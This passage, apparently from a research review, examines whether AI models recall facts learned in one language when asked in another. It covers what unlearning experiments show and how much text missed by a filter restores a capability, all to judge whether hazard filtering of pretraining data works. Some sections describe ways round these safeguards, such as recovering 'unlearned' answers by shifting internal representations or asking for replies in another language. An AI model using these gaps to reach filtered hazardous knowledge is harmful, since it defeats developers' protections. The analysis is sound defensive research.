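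A model that has stored a fact may fail to recall it when asked in another language. In an ordinary test, this failure looks the same as not knowing the fact, so researchers compare answers across languages or give the model hints.

### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had probably learned in a single language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A language model wrote a question and answer from each article, and people checked the questions and their translations. The set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

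The researchers report two scores. Overall success is the share of cases where a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score is calculated only on facts the model knows in the source language, and is the share of those facts that it also gets right in the other language.

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%, which implies that it recalled about 64% of the facts in their source languages. Four small open models recalled far fewer facts in the source languages and transferred only 17% to 40% of them. The transfer score appears to include questions in the source language, where any recalled fact automatically counts as transferred. Excluding those questions would lower Gemini's score to about 62%.

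Gemini 2.0 Flash had stored some of the facts it failed to recall, since hints helped it retrieve them. Its transfer score was 62.3% with no hint, 64.4% when the prompt told it in general terms to use its knowledge in other languages, 70.0% when the prompt named the source language, and 75.8% when the prompt also gave the title of the Wikipedia article. Overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3% when the prompt contained the source passage itself. The model could therefore read a passage in one language and answer in another, and its main difficulty was retrieving the fact from memory.

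The test assumes that a fact with no Wikipedia article in a language is also rare elsewhere in that language. If other English pages mention Meister's work, a model that answers correctly in English may have learned the fact from those pages rather than from text in another language. The researchers also excluded science and general knowledge because they wanted facts of mainly local interest, so their results provide little evidence about technical subjects. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

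### Facts learned in English

Many researchers have studied whether models can use English knowledge in other languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-7B, an open, mostly English model, through its training by testing saved versions of it on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They also counted the training documents that mentioned both each fact's subject and its answer.

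The chance of a correct answer correlated strongly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency (0.93). But the model recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question. In Korean, the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 402 documents, yet the model recalled 238 facts that appeared in fewer.

Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. The model's representations of these questions were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for questions about rare facts that it got wrong. But many of the recalled facts concern continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so the model may have guessed some of them.

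Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested transfer more directly by removing facts from the training data. They trained a small English model (572 million parameters) further on Persian. For 500 facts, they deleted every Persian sentence that named the fact's subject, such as Albert Einstein. They then had the model choose among five similar answers, so guessing would score 20%. Their transfer score is the model's accuracy in Persian on facts it got right in English.

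| Persian training data | Transfer score | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 26.0% | 55.2% |
| Sentences naming the subjects removed | 39.9% | 32.4% | 51.6% |
| Similar amount of other text removed | 61.6% | 47.2% | 54.2% |
| Everything kept | 59.7% | 46.6% | 52.6% |

The score of 39.9% is only 12.4 points above the 27.5% scored by the model without any Persian training. Learning Persian gave the model access to some of its English knowledge, but Oji and colleagues reasonably describe the transfer as limited. Removing a similar amount of other text did not lower the score, so the drop from 59.7% came from losing the facts.

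The removal also had to be thorough. When the researchers deleted only sentences containing both the subject and the answer, the transfer score was 48.9%, probably because the surrounding text still revealed some facts.

### Transfer into English

A hazard filter built for English removes hazardous English text but leaves the foreign text. Results for English facts recalled in Korean or Persian don't directly show whether a model can recall facts from that remaining text in English. *ECLeKTic* is closer to this case, because about nine in ten of its facts come from languages other than English. But only 345 of its 4,224 translated questions ask about those facts in English, and the main scores combine all the languages.

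How well facts transfer between languages can depend heavily on the direction. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average transfer score was 78.6% for facts from Hindi sources, but 59.6% for facts from other languages when the questions were in Hindi. If models generally recall facts better when answering in languages with more text, studies of transfer out of English may understate transfer into it.

The controlled training by Gaber's team bears most directly on filtering. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that "Arqous" is a spice made from celery stalks, and wrote many short texts about each. They divided the facts into 16 groups, which appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of the two training languages, in every combination. Some facts therefore appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English, much as if a filter had removed the English text and missed the Arabic. The researchers then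 fitted this equation:

English accuracy = *α* + *β*₁ × English mentions + *β*₂ × Arabic mentions

The ratio *β*₂/*β*₁ is the value of an Arabic mention relative to an English one. The team's main figure for its small model, 0.9%, averages both directions, and the ratio from Arabic to English alone was 0.64%. In the fitted equation, 1,000 English mentions raise English accuracy by about 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic mentions raise it by 0.3 points, with a 95% range from −2.9 to 3.6. The true effect of Arabic mentions could be zero, or it could be ten times the estimate, which would still be small.

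The Persian experiment contains a similar comparison, although Oji and colleagues designed it to measure transfer in the other direction. Keeping the Persian sentences about the 500 facts raised accuracy in Persian by 14 to 15 points. In English, accuracy rose by only 1.0 point compared with the full Persian data and 2.6 points compared with the data that had lost other text. With easier wrong answers, English accuracy fell slightly. Differences this small could be chance, and English text already covered most of the subjects well, so the Persian text had less to add.

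Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, set out to study transfer from other languages into English, using larger, finished models. They collected 1,060 Chinese, 1,345 Korean and 1,466 Arabic multiple-choice questions, mostly about facts, and asked each one in the original language and in machine-translated English. Each cell gives accuracy in the original language, then in English.

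| Model | Chinese questions | Korean questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5%, 54.5% | 63.6%, 60.3% | 61.6%, 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9%, 59.1% | 65.5%, 62.8% | 71.4%, 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7%, 52.8% | 69.6%, 62.1% | 79.9%, 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7%, 61.2% | 78.1%, 67.6% | 83.8%, 77.5% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, accuracy was roughly 3 to 10 points lower in English. The exceptions were Llama and Mistral on the Arabic questions, perhaps because both were weaker at understanding Arabic. Someone who tested these models only in English would usually underestimate what they knew, but not by much.

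These small gaps don't prove that most of the knowledge crossed between languages, because Kang and Kim did not control the training data and the models may have read many of the same facts in English. Translation errors could also have lowered the English scores, and multiple-choice questions allow some correct guesses. The study measures how far English tests fall short for ordinary models, whose training data included English text on the same subjects. A hazard filter would have removed much of that text, so the gap could be wider for a filtered model.

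The difference between Gemini's 65% and Gaber's 0.64% has several possible causes. Gemini is probably much larger than the models Gaber's team trained, many *ECLeKTic* language pairs share a script, and some of the *ECLeKTic* facts may have appeared in more than one language. Gaber's experiment rules out the last of these, so it is the cleaner measurement. But it used simple invented facts, a small model and two languages with little in common, and the team trained only one model for each set-up.

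### What makes transfer easier

A shared script helps a great deal. In *ECLeKTic*, facts transferred much more easily between languages that use Latin letters, including Indonesian, which isn't related to the European languages in the dataset. The lowest score for any pair was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. The highest was 100%, from German to Indonesian, although the dataset has only 16 German facts.

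Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found the same pattern in more recent models that reason before answering. After controlling for question difficulty and model ability, they found that a matching script predicted transfer better than the language or its family did. Giving the models the important names in their original spelling helped most when the scripts differed, so unfamiliar spellings of names seem to be a large part of the problem. The experiments with translated test questions also fit this pattern, since European languages generally raised English scores more than Asian ones did.

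Shared letters alone are not enough for transfer, however. Gaber's team rewrote Arabic in Latin letters and found no transfer (−0.3%, within the margin of error). They then replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the average value of a mention in the other language from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same change to Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Transfer seems to require tokens that have the same meaning in both languages. Related languages share many such words, but romanized Arabic shares few with English.

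In the experiment with two copies of English, the team also made matching words share part of their internal representation. The score rose from 8.6% when the words shared 20% of it to 82.7% when they shared 50%. Transfer may therefore rise steeply once two languages have enough in common. Estimates from Arabic and Russian could be far too low for German or Spanish, which Gaber's team did not test.

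The same may apply to technical text in any language. The team spelled its invented names differently in each script so that they would share no tokens. Technical names that stay the same in every language, such as *Apis mellifera*, may give a model a link to English that the made-up spice's name lacked.

Larger models know more facts, but the evidence is mixed on whether they transfer a larger share of them between languages. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. Gaber's English–Arabic figure rose from 0.9% to 5.9% in a model with about 20 times as many parameters. Another equation, which better fits how learning levels off after many repetitions, gave estimates of 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. Gaber's team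 prefers the first, simpler equation because it separates the effects of the two languages more clearly, but the apparent benefit of size depends on that choice.

Reasoning can help models recall some facts that they miss when asked an ordinary question. When Kang and Kim told models to think in the original language and answer in English, English accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 3.2 points. More elaborate methods do better. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports gains of up to 21% in knowledge transfer on *ECLeKTic* from having models search their knowledge through several languages. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models to consider different possible spellings of foreign names, which narrowed the gap between scripts. None of these methods requires new facts in the training data, so a model that fails an English test might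 pass it after better prompting or some training in how to reason.

Repetition affects recall within a language as well as transfer between languages. When Gaber's team trained models on a single language, recall improved fastest over roughly the first 300 mentions of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. In the Persian experiment, subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in English barely transferred, while those mentioned 100,000 to 10 million times had transfer scores of 46% to 51%. An unusual beekeeping method that appears on one German page is therefore unlikely to come up in an English answer. Basic methods are a greater concern because many pages describe them.

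### From single facts to procedures

All these experiments test single facts, such as who dubbed an actor or what a spice is made of. A procedure, such as moving a swarm of bees into a new hive, involves a series of steps that must be in the right order and have the right details. None of these studies trained a model on a procedure in one language and then asked for it in another.

If a model had to retrieve each step of a procedure separately, weak transfer between languages would make long procedures hard to recall in full. If each step had a 65% chance of being recalled in English, the chance of recalling all the steps would be 0.65⁵, or about 12%, for a five-step procedure and about 1% for a ten-step one. But steps that appear together in a text probably aren't independent. A model that retrieves the beginning of a procedure it learned in German may be more likely to recall the rest.

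A model may also be able to work out some steps without having read them. A hazard filter leaves most general science in the training data, so the model can learn from English text how to measure, mix or handle ordinary materials. It would then need only the specialised details from the German text that the filter missed.

Research on general skills is also inconclusive. Kang and Kim say language ability and reasoning transfer between languages more easily than facts, because these skills depend less on having seen particular information. However, Gaber and colleagues cite work in which models struggled to use mathematical reasoning and coding outside their main training language. A procedure combines facts with skills, so it could transfer better or worse than a single fact, such as the one about the spice made from celery.

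Researchers could repeat Gaber's experiment with invented procedures, such as a ten-step recipe for a drink that doesn't exist. They could include the recipe only in the German training data, then ask the model for it in English, count the correct steps and check their order. A multiple-choice test would be less useful, because a model can recognise a correct step without being able to produce the sequence.

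### Weak recall in English is not absence

A model that fails to answer a question in English may still contain the knowledge. The models in Gaber's experiment learned facts well when the mentions were in the same language as the question, so a person who asked about the celery spice in Arabic could get a correct answer even if the same question failed in English.

Poor transfer between languages therefore protects mainly against people who use only English, and even they could translate a correct answer from another language. *ECLeKTic* shows that models have little trouble working across languages once the relevant text is in the prompt. A model that can write out in German how to move a beehive can probably then explain it in English.

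To check whether a filter worked, a developer should test the trained model in English and in the languages of any text the filter may have missed. If the model fails in English but succeeds in German, it has hazardous knowledge despite the filter. If it fails in both, even after hints and careful prompting, the developer has much better evidence that the model never learned the hazardous material.

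## What unlearning experiments show about where multilingual knowledge is stored

Unlearning experiments can also test whether a model's languages share stored knowledge. Researchers remove a fact from a model in one language, then check whether the model can still give it in others. Suppose a model has learned, in both English and German, that an invented beekeeper named Clara Voss keeps her hives on a church roof. The researchers train it to stop answering English questions about her, then ask in German where her hives are. If it can't answer, the two languages probably shared one stored version of the fact. If it can, it may have a separate German copy, or German questions may reach the same copy by a different route.

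German text that a filter misses can help a model answer English questions only if the two languages share at least part of their storage. If unlearning a fact in English also removes the German answers, the languages may share storage, or the unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it lost much else too. If the German answers survive, the fact may be stored separately in each language, or the model may have only learned to stop giving the answer in English.

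### How the experiments work

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies as its starting points. Choi, Min and Choo (2024) found that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. Lu and Koehn (2025) found that false information learned in a single language can spread through a model, and that unlearning methods designed around English don't fully remove it.

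Later studies cover more languages and methods. Dehghanpour Farashah's group taught a model facts in ten languages and then unlearned some of them in one language at a time. Shao, Jin and colleagues did the same in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026). Two other groups mainly taught each model in a single language: Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), and Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026). Lizzo and Heck compared the widest range of methods in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

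| Study | Models | Language and script variants | Unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues | Aya Expanse 8B | 10 | 3 |
| Lizzo and Heck | Seven, from the Llama, Mistral and Aya families | 7 | 7 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 3 |
| Skow and colleagues | Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | 174 | 3 |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 6 |

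Every group except Shao's used translations of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them before fine-tuning. These groups fine-tuned a model on all the authors and then made it unlearn between 1% and 10% of them. Several groups compared the result with a reference model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

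Among the unlearning methods, gradient ascent trains the model to give a lower probability to correct answers about the facts it should forget. Gradient difference does the same but adds ordinary training on the facts the model should keep. Preference methods train the model to avoid the correct answer, and some also train it to prefer "I don't know". RMU, introduced with the WMDP questions, disrupts the model's internal representations of the material it should forget.

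Skow's group measures how much of a fact is still accessible with this ratio:

residual access = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (*p*₂ − *p*₀)

Here *p*₂ is the average probability of the correct answer after the model has learned the facts, *p*₁ is the probability after unlearning, and *p*₀ is the reference model's probability. If these are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, residual access is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A value of 0 means the model does no better than one that never saw the facts.

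### When the model learned the facts in every language

The two studies that taught models facts in ten languages reached nearly opposite results. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning a fact in one language mostly left it intact in the others. After unlearning in English, for example, the model named the wrong prize when asked in English what an invented author had won, but the right one when asked in another language. In some language pairs, however, unlearning in one language cut the probability of correct answers in the other to between 20% and 38% of its earlier value. All three unlearning methods produced similar patterns.

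In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, forgetting spread from one language to almost all the others. They taught a model facts about real events after the release of Llama 3.1, and it then answered 70% of the questions exactly right. After unlearning in one language with negative preference optimization (NPO), it answered 0.6% correctly in that language and 3.3% on average in the other nine. A reference model that had never learned the facts scored 7.4%. With each of the six unlearning methods, the average for the other languages fell below that score.

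Some language pairs differ greatly from the averages. With gradient difference, unlearning in one language left the word-overlap score in another at 0.519, compared with an average of 0.766 before unlearning. When the two languages were swapped, the score fell to 0.009.

The choice of method can't explain the contrast, because both groups tested gradient difference and NPO. The amount of material to be forgotten probably explains more. Dehghanpour Farashah's model was trained to forget two authors out of 200. Shao's was trained to forget half of what it had been taught, because the researchers paired each fact to be forgotten with one similar fact to be kept, for instance a fact about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton.

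Unlearning with NPO also damaged the matched facts, which the model was supposed to keep. The model still answered 68% of questions about them in the treated language, but its score in the other languages fell from 70% to 28%. The training had included these facts only in the treated language, so nothing protected them in the others. If unlearning facts about one hurricane also removes most facts about another, the loss of facts in other languages is weak evidence that the languages share storage for any particular fact.

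Dehghanpour Farashah's group also found that side effects on the model's knowledge of authors it should remember followed the same pattern between languages as the forgetting did. Some of the spread of forgetting in that study may therefore be damage too.

A test of general ability can miss the loss of specific facts. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tried to make the model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the others. Gradient ascent, one of the six methods they tested, lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual reading test only slightly, from 80.9% to 78.7%, but cut its score on the matched facts in the targeted language from 79% to 3%. None of the six methods kept the forgetting within one language.

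### When the model learned the facts in one language

Teaching a model facts in one language makes it easier to see how well it can use them in others. Skow and colleagues taught each of three models in 27 languages separately, producing 81 taught models, and tested these in 174 combinations of language and script. In the taught language, training raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

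The researchers then applied unlearning to the facts in the taught language and stopped each run after about the same amount of forgetting in that language. The table shows how much of the acquired access disappeared. A figure above 100% means the correct answer became less probable than in the reference model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Method | Question and answer in the treated language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
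|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% |

Skow's group reports that unlearning closed fewer than 20% of the alternative routes as fully as the treated one across the whole benchmark. The table shows how much such figures depend on the method and the cut-off. Gradient difference looks most thorough, but the 111% suggests that it pushed the model below the level of not knowing the facts. With RMU, each model's worst language kept 75% of its acquired access on average.

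Xiang and colleagues chose English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish to separate the effect of a shared script from that of a shared language family. They taught a model about a set of authors in one of the five languages, then made it unlearn two of those authors in the same language or a different one. Unlearning in the same language lowered the model's score in that language by 77 to 95 points. When they used a different language for unlearning, the change in the model's score in the original language ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 55.

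The largest loss was in Qwen2.5 after it had learned the facts in Turkish. It could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English reduced its Turkish score from 99% to 44%. Unlearning in English must have affected something that Turkish answers also depended on.

The same study provides less evidence on whether forgetting in the taught language spreads to other languages. Before unlearning, the models answered so few questions correctly in the other languages (4% to 16% for Qwen2.5) that their scores could not fall much.

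### Unlearning often hides a fact without erasing it

A fact that survives unlearning in another language may be a shared fact that unlearning has blocked on only one route, rather than a separate copy. The clearest example comes from a test within a single language. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in Hindi using questions in Latin letters and answers in Hindi script. For one question about an invented author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

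The expected answer was the same in both cases. The model could have stored it twice, once for each spelling of the question, but it seems more likely that unlearning blocked one way of reaching it. Unlearning with Hindi-script questions likewise had much less effect on questions in Latin letters.

Wording can affect the results of unlearning even within English. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.827 for one wording of a question about an author's name and 0.621 for another. This difference doesn't mean that the model stores a separate copy of the name for each wording, and a fact's survival in German doesn't prove that there is a separate German copy. Heavier unlearning may block more wordings at once. In Shao's experiments, rephrasing a question rarely brought back a forgotten answer.

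Xiang and colleagues found further signs inside the models that the facts were still there. For the same question, a model's early and middle layers looked much the same before and after unlearning. Most of the change was in the later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language.

The researchers then tried to reverse the change. They made a second model forget a different group of authors and recorded how its internal representations of English questions shifted. This shift contained no information about the authors in the test. When they subtracted the shift from the first model's representations as it answered, Qwen2.5 recovered about half of the lost knowledge and Gemma 2 about 90%. Random changes of the same size recovered much less. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the test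 questions to find the most that an attacker could recover.

The correction used only English questions, but it also restored some answers in the other four languages. This also complicates the opposite inference, that two languages share a fact if unlearning removes it from both. If unlearning creates a general signal to withhold answers that works in several languages, a fact can disappear in German even if English and German never shared it.

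Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained the same model to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality. Training in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, a much wider effect than they had found with invented authors. The model had learned the stereotypes in pretraining, so the wider effect may mean that languages share pretrained knowledge more than fine-tuned facts. Or the model may have learned a habit of choosing "Unknown", which could spread easily between languages. The researchers had to add a constraint to stop it from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions.

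### Evidence for a shared part and a separate part

Lizzo and Heck tried to locate the shared knowledge in the model's weights. They compared seven unlearning methods in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. When they unlearned in English and tested in Spanish, or the reverse, six of the methods failed the TOFU test for forgetting, and most of these also left the multilingual models close to useless. The seventh method, their own, finds and removes the directions in the weights that the facts depend on. In Llama 3, it passed the test in Spanish after unlearning in English, and the model's general ability score fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

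They then used this method to split those directions into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each language. When they removed the shared part, the model forgot the facts in every language but kept most of its general ability. When they removed the remainder for one language, the model forgot the facts almost only in that language.

This is the best evidence among these studies for shared storage, because the researchers changed the weights directly and saw a different result for each part. It suggests that storage is only partly shared between languages. A model may keep the core of a fact in a form that all languages use, but also need language-specific parts to recognise a question or produce an answer. Results on romanized text fit this account, since forgetting in English carried over better to Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters than in their usual scripts, perhaps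 because languages written in the same script share more of these parts.

The result needs independent confirmation. Lizzo and Heck developed the method, have a patent application related to it, and don't report trying to recover the forgotten facts. None of the other four groups tested the method.

A simpler experiment by Xiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked Qwen2.5 questions in one language but told it to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. Scores rose by 5 to 61 points, depending on the languages. The model had often interpreted the question correctly and retrieved the fact but failed to produce the answer in the language of the question. Unlearning also tended to spread further between languages where this instruction raised scores more (a correlation of 0.50).

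### Why the studies disagree

How far forgetting spreads between two languages depends partly on how closely they are related. Xiang's group found that it spread most between languages with the same script and family, and that languages with more pretraining text had a stronger effect on others. Dehghanpour Farashah's group found that similar grammar mattered most, though its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 explain at most 16% of the variation. They also found, contrary to Lu and Koehn, that forgetting did not always spread mainly from languages with a lot of text.

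How the model learned the facts also matters. Fine-tuning on ten translations of the same question may build ten fairly separate links between the question and its answer. A model fine-tuned in one language has only one such link, so if it can answer in other languages, that ability must come from something the languages share within the model. In pretraining, a fact appears in many contexts and usually many times, which may connect it to other knowledge more firmly than brief fine-tuning on questions and answers does.

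Almost all the evidence comes from models fine-tuned on facts about invented people or recent events. The main exception is the experiment on stereotypes, which are general associations. None of these studies tested a technical subject that a model had learned in pretraining, so none tested the kind of knowledge found in hazardous documents.

Unlearning results can differ even between invented authors and ordinary documents. Skow and colleagues developed a way to choose three languages for unlearning that would spread the forgetting as far as possible. With invented authors, it reduced residual access in untreated languages by 8% to 27% compared with an average choice of languages. With news articles translated by people into eight languages, the reduction was at most 6%.

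### What carries over to filtering

Unlearning starts with a model that knows a fact, and it often blocks access to the fact without removing it. If a filter has removed every document containing the fact from the training data, the model has no knowledge of it to block. The share of routes that stay open after unlearning therefore doesn't predict how often a filtered model will answer in other languages. The success of Xiang's correction also doesn't mean that the same method could recover knowledge from a filtered model. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted fine-tuning better than models with safeguards added later, which is consistent with this difference.

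The reference models in these experiments resemble a perfectly filtered model, because they were never trained on the facts in any language. A filter with a language gap instead produces a model trained on text about a subject in German but not in English. Xiang's group made such models before any unlearning. After training on facts about the authors in German, Qwen2.5 answered 90% of the questions in German and 16% in English. When the researchers asked in English but requested replies in German, the score rose by 33 points, to about half.

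This is more worrying for filtering than the results after unlearning, because an English speaker would only need to ask in English for a German reply. The models had learned simple facts through brief fine-tuning, though, so the figures may differ for technical knowledge scattered through a pretraining corpus.

The evidence for a shared core is also relevant to selective gradient masking, which requires German text that the filter missed to train the same reserved parameters as the labelled English text. Lizzo and Heck's results suggest that the shared part of the knowledge might end up in those parameters, but the language-specific part might not. It is encouraging that removing the shared part was enough to make their model forget in every language, but they worked with a finished model and did not study how knowledge comes to be stored during training.

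A developer might also consider using unlearning to remove knowledge that a model learned from text the filter missed. Unlearning in English alone would probably leave much of that knowledge accessible in other languages. Skow and colleagues tested the effect of covering more languages in nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English only, 55% of the models' answers still revealed the targeted facts in full. This fell to 20% with the best choice of three languages and 14% with all six. But the share of unreadable answers rose from 3% to 13% and then 17%.

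Such a repair would also make the filter harder to evaluate. If the developer tests the model only after unlearning, a low score could mean that the filter caught the hazardous text or that unlearning is suppressing what the model learned from text the filter missed. To tell these apart, the developer has to test the model before any unlearning.

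## How much missed text restores a capability

Even if a filter misses some German beekeeping pages and the model can use part of them in English, that part may be too little to matter. The direct test would be to remove beekeeping from the English half of a corpus, leave it in the German half, train a model on both halves and question it in English. No one appears to have published this. Oji and colleagues ran the reverse, removing facts from Persian text and keeping them in English. Gaber and colleagues included facts that appeared only in Arabic, but these were separate invented facts, not a whole subject.

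The best remaining evidence comes from experiments that left known amounts of unwanted material in the training data. Almost none of them tested a model in a different language from that material, so they show how much text a model needs, but not how much German text it needs to answer in English.

### How a skill weakens as its examples disappear

Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this most precisely, mainly with chess, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded games and limited their training on one skill, getting out of check, which players must do on about 7% of boards. The models read complete games but learned from only a fraction *f* of the replies to a check. To separate the skill from general ability, they compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else.

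For this skill, the results closely fit a simple relation:

odds of a legal reply = odds after full training × (*f* + *τ*)/(1 + *τ*)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance is odds of 9. *τ* is how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the corpus, relative to what the skill's own examples add. It was about 0.15 in models that predicted chess poorly and about 0.015 in those that predicted it well. The table applies the relation to a position where full training would give a 90% chance of a legal reply.

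| Share of examples left | Weaker model (*τ* = 0.15) | Stronger model (*τ* = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% | 82% |
| 10% | 66% | 50% |
| 2% | 57% | 24% |
| None | 54% | 12% |

Removing half of the examples has little effect. In the stronger model, most of the loss comes from removing the remaining half. If a technical subject followed the same pattern, a filter that caught half of the German pages about it would do little to stop a model from learning the subject in German.

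If a subject is rare, the share of its text left in the corpus is roughly 1 minus the filter's recall. The share is higher for common subjects, such as checks in chess. About 94% of games contain a check, so when the researchers discarded such games and drew replacements, most of the replacements contained checks too. By their formula, a game filter with 98% recall would still leave 26% of the usual density of examples. Hazardous documents are rare enough for this effect to be negligible.

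The relation also held for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities. For other skills, including a second board game and a notation for molecules, Marosi and Antal had to fit constants separately. Nobody has fitted them for a weapons-related subject or anything close to one.

The study's nearest equivalent to a technical subject was Rust, a programming language. The researchers filtered the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model until 3% of the usual amount of Rust remained. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model, and 18% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45%. The researchers didn't train a 7-billion-parameter model without any Rust, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining ability came from the 3% that the filter missed and how much came from other programming languages.

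The effect of missed text also depends on which part of a subject it covers. Marosi and Antal took a model trained only on games without a check and taught it 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. On held-out knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. By analogy, even if a filter missed many German pages on catching swarms, they might teach a model very little about bee diseases.

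### Slower learning with token-level filtering

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as lost computing power. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text with medical content removed, measured how well each model predicted medical papers, and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. An unfiltered model could match the largest document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of its training compute, and the largest token-filtered model with less than a seven-thousandth.

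In token-level filtering, a classifier labels each token using the text on both sides of it. The developer can leave the flagged tokens in the training text without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a marker. Replacing them gave the 7,000-fold slowdown. Token-level filtering can remove a medical sentence from a travel article and keep the rest, whereas a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. After being trained to answer multiple-choice questions, the token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

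The slowdown grew with model size, and Marosi and Antal's results help reconcile this with the concern that larger models need more accurate filters. As a model improves, *τ* falls, so the same missing share of examples puts it further behind an unfiltered model. But a better model also needs less data to catch up once the examples return. The best chess models that had never learned from a reply to check needed at most 0.78% of the tokens training from scratch would take to catch up, or 3.1–7.5% including a short warm-up.

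The models needed so little to catch up because they already had most of the skill. Some had trained only on games without a check. When faced with a check, they ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models. They mainly lacked the rule that a player must respond to a check. A model trained on filtered text may be in a similar position if ordinary biology and chemistry have taught it most of a hazardous skill. A small amount of missed text could then matter more than its share of the corpus suggests.

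### Random labelling errors and language errors

To test how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting corpora. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its labels raises this to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further errors reduced its effectiveness by progressively smaller amounts.

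This is a warning about imperfect filters in general, but random errors leave isolated medical words scattered through every kind of document, while a filter that can't recognise German leaves whole German articles, with every step of a procedure in order. The chess experiments hint that a model learns more from whole documents than from scattered fragments. Removing whole games delayed the skill only 78–87% as much as thinning individual replies to the same share.

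Lowering the threshold partly made up for the weakness. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Heavier filtering gave larger models a better balance between lost medical ability and retained general ability, but it also made them worse at everything.

Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier and used its labels to train a larger one. The larger classifier was better than the small one at the token level but consistently worse at the document level. In languages with few reliable labels, a token-level classifier might therefore get more out of the rough labels that translation or a language model can provide, but they tested only English text.

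### Containing missed text inside the model

Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the damage from missed text instead of reducing its amount. With their method, selective gradient masking, labelled unwanted text trains only a reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes after training. The model still processes this text with all its parameters, but the training program sets the adjustments (the gradient) to zero outside the reserved part. Text that the classifier missed can change the whole model, so the method's success depends on how much of the knowledge in that text ends up outside the reserved part.

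The researchers tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of 2,048 other units. They varied the share of Spanish text left unlabelled from none to all, and compared masking with ordinary filtering, which deletes the labelled Spanish and trains on everything else.

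Under ordinary filtering, the model's ability to predict Spanish rose quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text. But even 1% of that text was about 7 million tokens, since the reported figures imply a total of about 720 million. Hazardous text makes up a far smaller share of a real corpus than Spanish did of this one.

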